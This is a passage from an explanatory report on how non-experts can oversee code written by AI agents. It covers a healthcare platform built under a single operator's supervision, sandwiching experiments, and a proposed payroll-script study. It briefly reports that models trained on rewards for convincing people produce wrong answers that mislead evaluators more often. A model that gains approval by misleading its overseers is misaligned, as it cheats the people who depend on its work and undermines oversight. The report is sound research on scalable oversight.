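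The 47.9% comes from a small model working on difficult problems, with a reward the researchers designed to resemble a hurried person's checks, so it isn't an estimate for current agents. When they instead rewarded the model for passing all of a problem's tests, it got better at the task, and its remaining mistakes misled people far less often. How convincing an agent's mistakes are therefore depends partly on its training, which a user can't inspect.

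### A healthcare platform without code review

The students in these experiments had minutes to judge a short program, but *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes an operator who spent months supervising a large one. Claude agents built the software, a platform that helped a healthcare practice with note-taking, scheduling and payroll. The operator had no formal training in software engineering and couldn't have built the platform herself. The paper doesn't report what she knew about healthcare or payroll. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her in June and August 2026 and compared her account with six months of project records.

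She described each feature and approved the agent's plan before it wrote any code. The new code then had to pass the project's tests and a review by a separate agent that hadn't seen the conversation. After that, she tried the feature herself in a staging system, a private copy of the platform. Nothing reached the real platform without her approval, and the agents had no access to real patient data. For difficult decisions, she asked models from several companies the same question separately and compared their answers.

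Staging worked well for anything she could see, such as a page or a booking. Most of the serious problems were in parts of the system that she could judge only through reports from other software:

- Several backup monitors checked that steps in the backup process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed.
- An audit stopped running and produced no failure message.
- A report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result. If two of ten checks never ran and the other eight passed, such a report would show 100%.
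- A monitor mistook a long but legitimate job for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the platform.

In each case, the operator took reassurance about one thing as evidence of another. The payroll clerk could make the same mistake with a message such as "payroll saved and backed up", which may mean only that the script started the backup. The clerk can test the claim without reading code by restoring last week's file from the backup and opening it.

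The operator learned to do something similar. She told the researchers, "I don't trust a test just because it passes." When an agent added a test for a fault, she had the fault put back to confirm that the test would fail. Programmers use the same idea in mutation testing. By the end of the six months, she still couldn't review the code, but she had gained some expertise in testing.

Ferris and Bonilla also compared the project's accumulated checks with four public sources of security requirements that nobody had consulted when creating the checks. The checks addressed 69 of the 84 items, or 82%. This is encouraging, but the models had probably been trained on those sources, and an item counted as covered if a relevant check existed, which doesn't show that the platform was secure. The 15 missing items also illustrate a difficulty for non-experts, who can't learn from incidents about a weakness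 that hasn't caused one yet.

A single case can't show how often this way of working succeeds. The operator had helped create the platform and the way it was supervised, which may have made her account too favourable. Nobody measured how many faults remained, or whether she would have had fewer with an expert.

### What experienced developers do differently

Some of the healthcare operator's methods resemble those of professional developers. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 developers, each with at least three years' experience, use coding agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes. They divided the work of supervision into seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching the agent, fixing code by hand and updating instructions for later use. They also found, from online discussions, that developers coped with the workload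 in three ways that the operator used too: putting more effort into planning, having other agents do some of the supervision and turning repeated advice into reusable instructions.

But she couldn't fix or review code herself. A developer can take over the work when an agent keeps failing, while a non-expert can only describe the problem again, try another agent or find someone to help. Developers can also read the code to decide what to test. A non-expert has to get ideas for tests from the task, past incidents or a model.

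This difference may be shrinking, because developers who rely on agents also understand less of their own code. Ferris and Bonilla cite a 2026 experiment by Balepur and colleagues, *(Im)Paired Programming*, in which coding agents helped people complete an initial task but reduced their understanding of the code. When participants then had to extend the program without an agent, most of the earlier advantage disappeared. Ferris and Bonilla also cite a study that quotes a developer whose weekly output had grown from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000. Nobody reads that much code carefully every week, so some professionals now depend on execution feedback much as the clerk does, although they still know which kinds of fault to look for.

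### Sandwiching

None of this evidence measures how much execution feedback helps a non-expert supervise a capable agent. The spreadsheet users worked without an agent, the participants in the two experiments with AI could program, and the healthcare platform had no comparison group.

Ajeya Cotra proposed a suitable experiment in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). It uses a task that a model does better than one group of people but worse than another. The first group must get good work from the model without help from the second, which then scores the result. The method is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the two groups. Researchers can use it to study how people might supervise a model that knows more than they do, while others can still tell whether they succeeded.

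Bowman and colleagues carried out a simple version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). People without specialist knowledge answered difficult exam questions, and questions about long texts that they had no time to read in full. They could discuss each question with an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. They did substantially better with the assistant than without it, and also better than the assistant did alone. They evidently used some of its knowledge while rejecting some of its mistakes.

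That result may depend on how the assistant was trained. Wen and colleagues used the same set of long texts in another part of their study, where 35 people had three minutes to judge an answer and the model's argument for it. After the model was trained with rewards for arguments people found convincing, participants accepted 65.1% of its wrong answers, up from 41.0%. A sandwiching experiment should therefore include more than one model. Otherwise it may show only that people can supervise a model whose mistakes are obvious.

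Code is easier to check than answers to exam questions because people can run it. An argument for a wrong answer may contain nothing a reader can test, but a clerk can enter any week into a payroll script and see what figure it produces.

### An experiment with payroll scripts

In a sandwiching experiment for code, researchers could collect written pay policies from real firms. These would include rules for night shifts and public holidays, because current agents would seldom get the simple overtime rule wrong once someone had stated it. Payroll clerks would write requests based on the policies, and coding agents would write scripts from the requests. The mistakes would be more realistic than planted faults because they would arise naturally, many of them from something a clerk left out.

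A payroll specialist and an experienced programmer work together to score every script, with no time limit. They test it on hidden timesheets, read the code and try to open the pay file from another account. They record wrong pay and poor security separately because a good result on one could hide a bad result on the other.

Other people then judge the scripts without seeing these scores. Each person receives the pay policy, the request and the agent's final report, and decides whether to approve the script. The groups differ in what else they receive:

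| Group | Who they are | What else they receive |
|---|---|---|
| Report only | Payroll clerks | Nothing |
| Execution feedback | Payroll clerks | The script to run, a year of old timesheets and pay slips, and test weeks that a model proposes |
| Feedback without domain knowledge | Office workers who have never done payroll | The same as the second group |
| Code review | Programmers | The same as the second group, and the code |

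Comparing the first two groups shows how much execution feedback helps. Comparing the second and third shows how much of that benefit depends on knowing payroll, and the fourth shows what reading the code adds. Everyone should have the same time, because running a script on a year of timesheets could otherwise help merely by making people spend longer on the task.

Youden's *J*, the measure used above for AI reviewers, gives each group a score that it can't raise simply by rejecting everything. The share of the programmers' advantage that execution feedback provides is then:

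(*J* with feedback − *J* with report only) / (*J* with code review − *J* with report only)

If the three scores were 0.55, 0.10 and 0.75, this would be (0.55 − 0.10) / (0.75 − 0.10), or 69%. The researchers should calculate it separately for wrong pay and security, because feedback might well provide most of the advantage for pay and almost none for the exposed file.

The experiment would need more people than the earlier studies had. Suppose feedback lowers the share of wrong scripts that clerks approve from 50% to 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this drop at the usual 5% significance level, the experiment would need about 93 independent judgements of wrong scripts in each group. Judgements by the same person aren't independent, because some people are more careful than others. If each person judges six wrong scripts and the correlation between one person's judgements is 0.1, each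 group would need about 140 judgements, which takes 24 people.

Judging finished scripts tests only part of the clerk's job. In a second stage, each clerk would write a request, supervise an agent for an hour and hand over a script when satisfied, with or without execution feedback. The experts would score these scripts in the same way. This stage would also cover mistakes in the request and test whether clerks can get the faults they find corrected. The results would be harder to interpret because every clerk would be judging a different script. Fakhoury and colleagues kept the programs the same for everyone to avoid this problem.

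Both stages should let people ask for an expert instead of approving or rejecting a script. The researchers could compare the scripts that clerks referred to an expert with those that turned out to need one, since clerks who refer every script save no expert time and those who never do will approve problems they can't see. A clerk who has checked every pay figure may feel no need to ask about the security of the pay file, so some groups should also receive a standard list of security questions.
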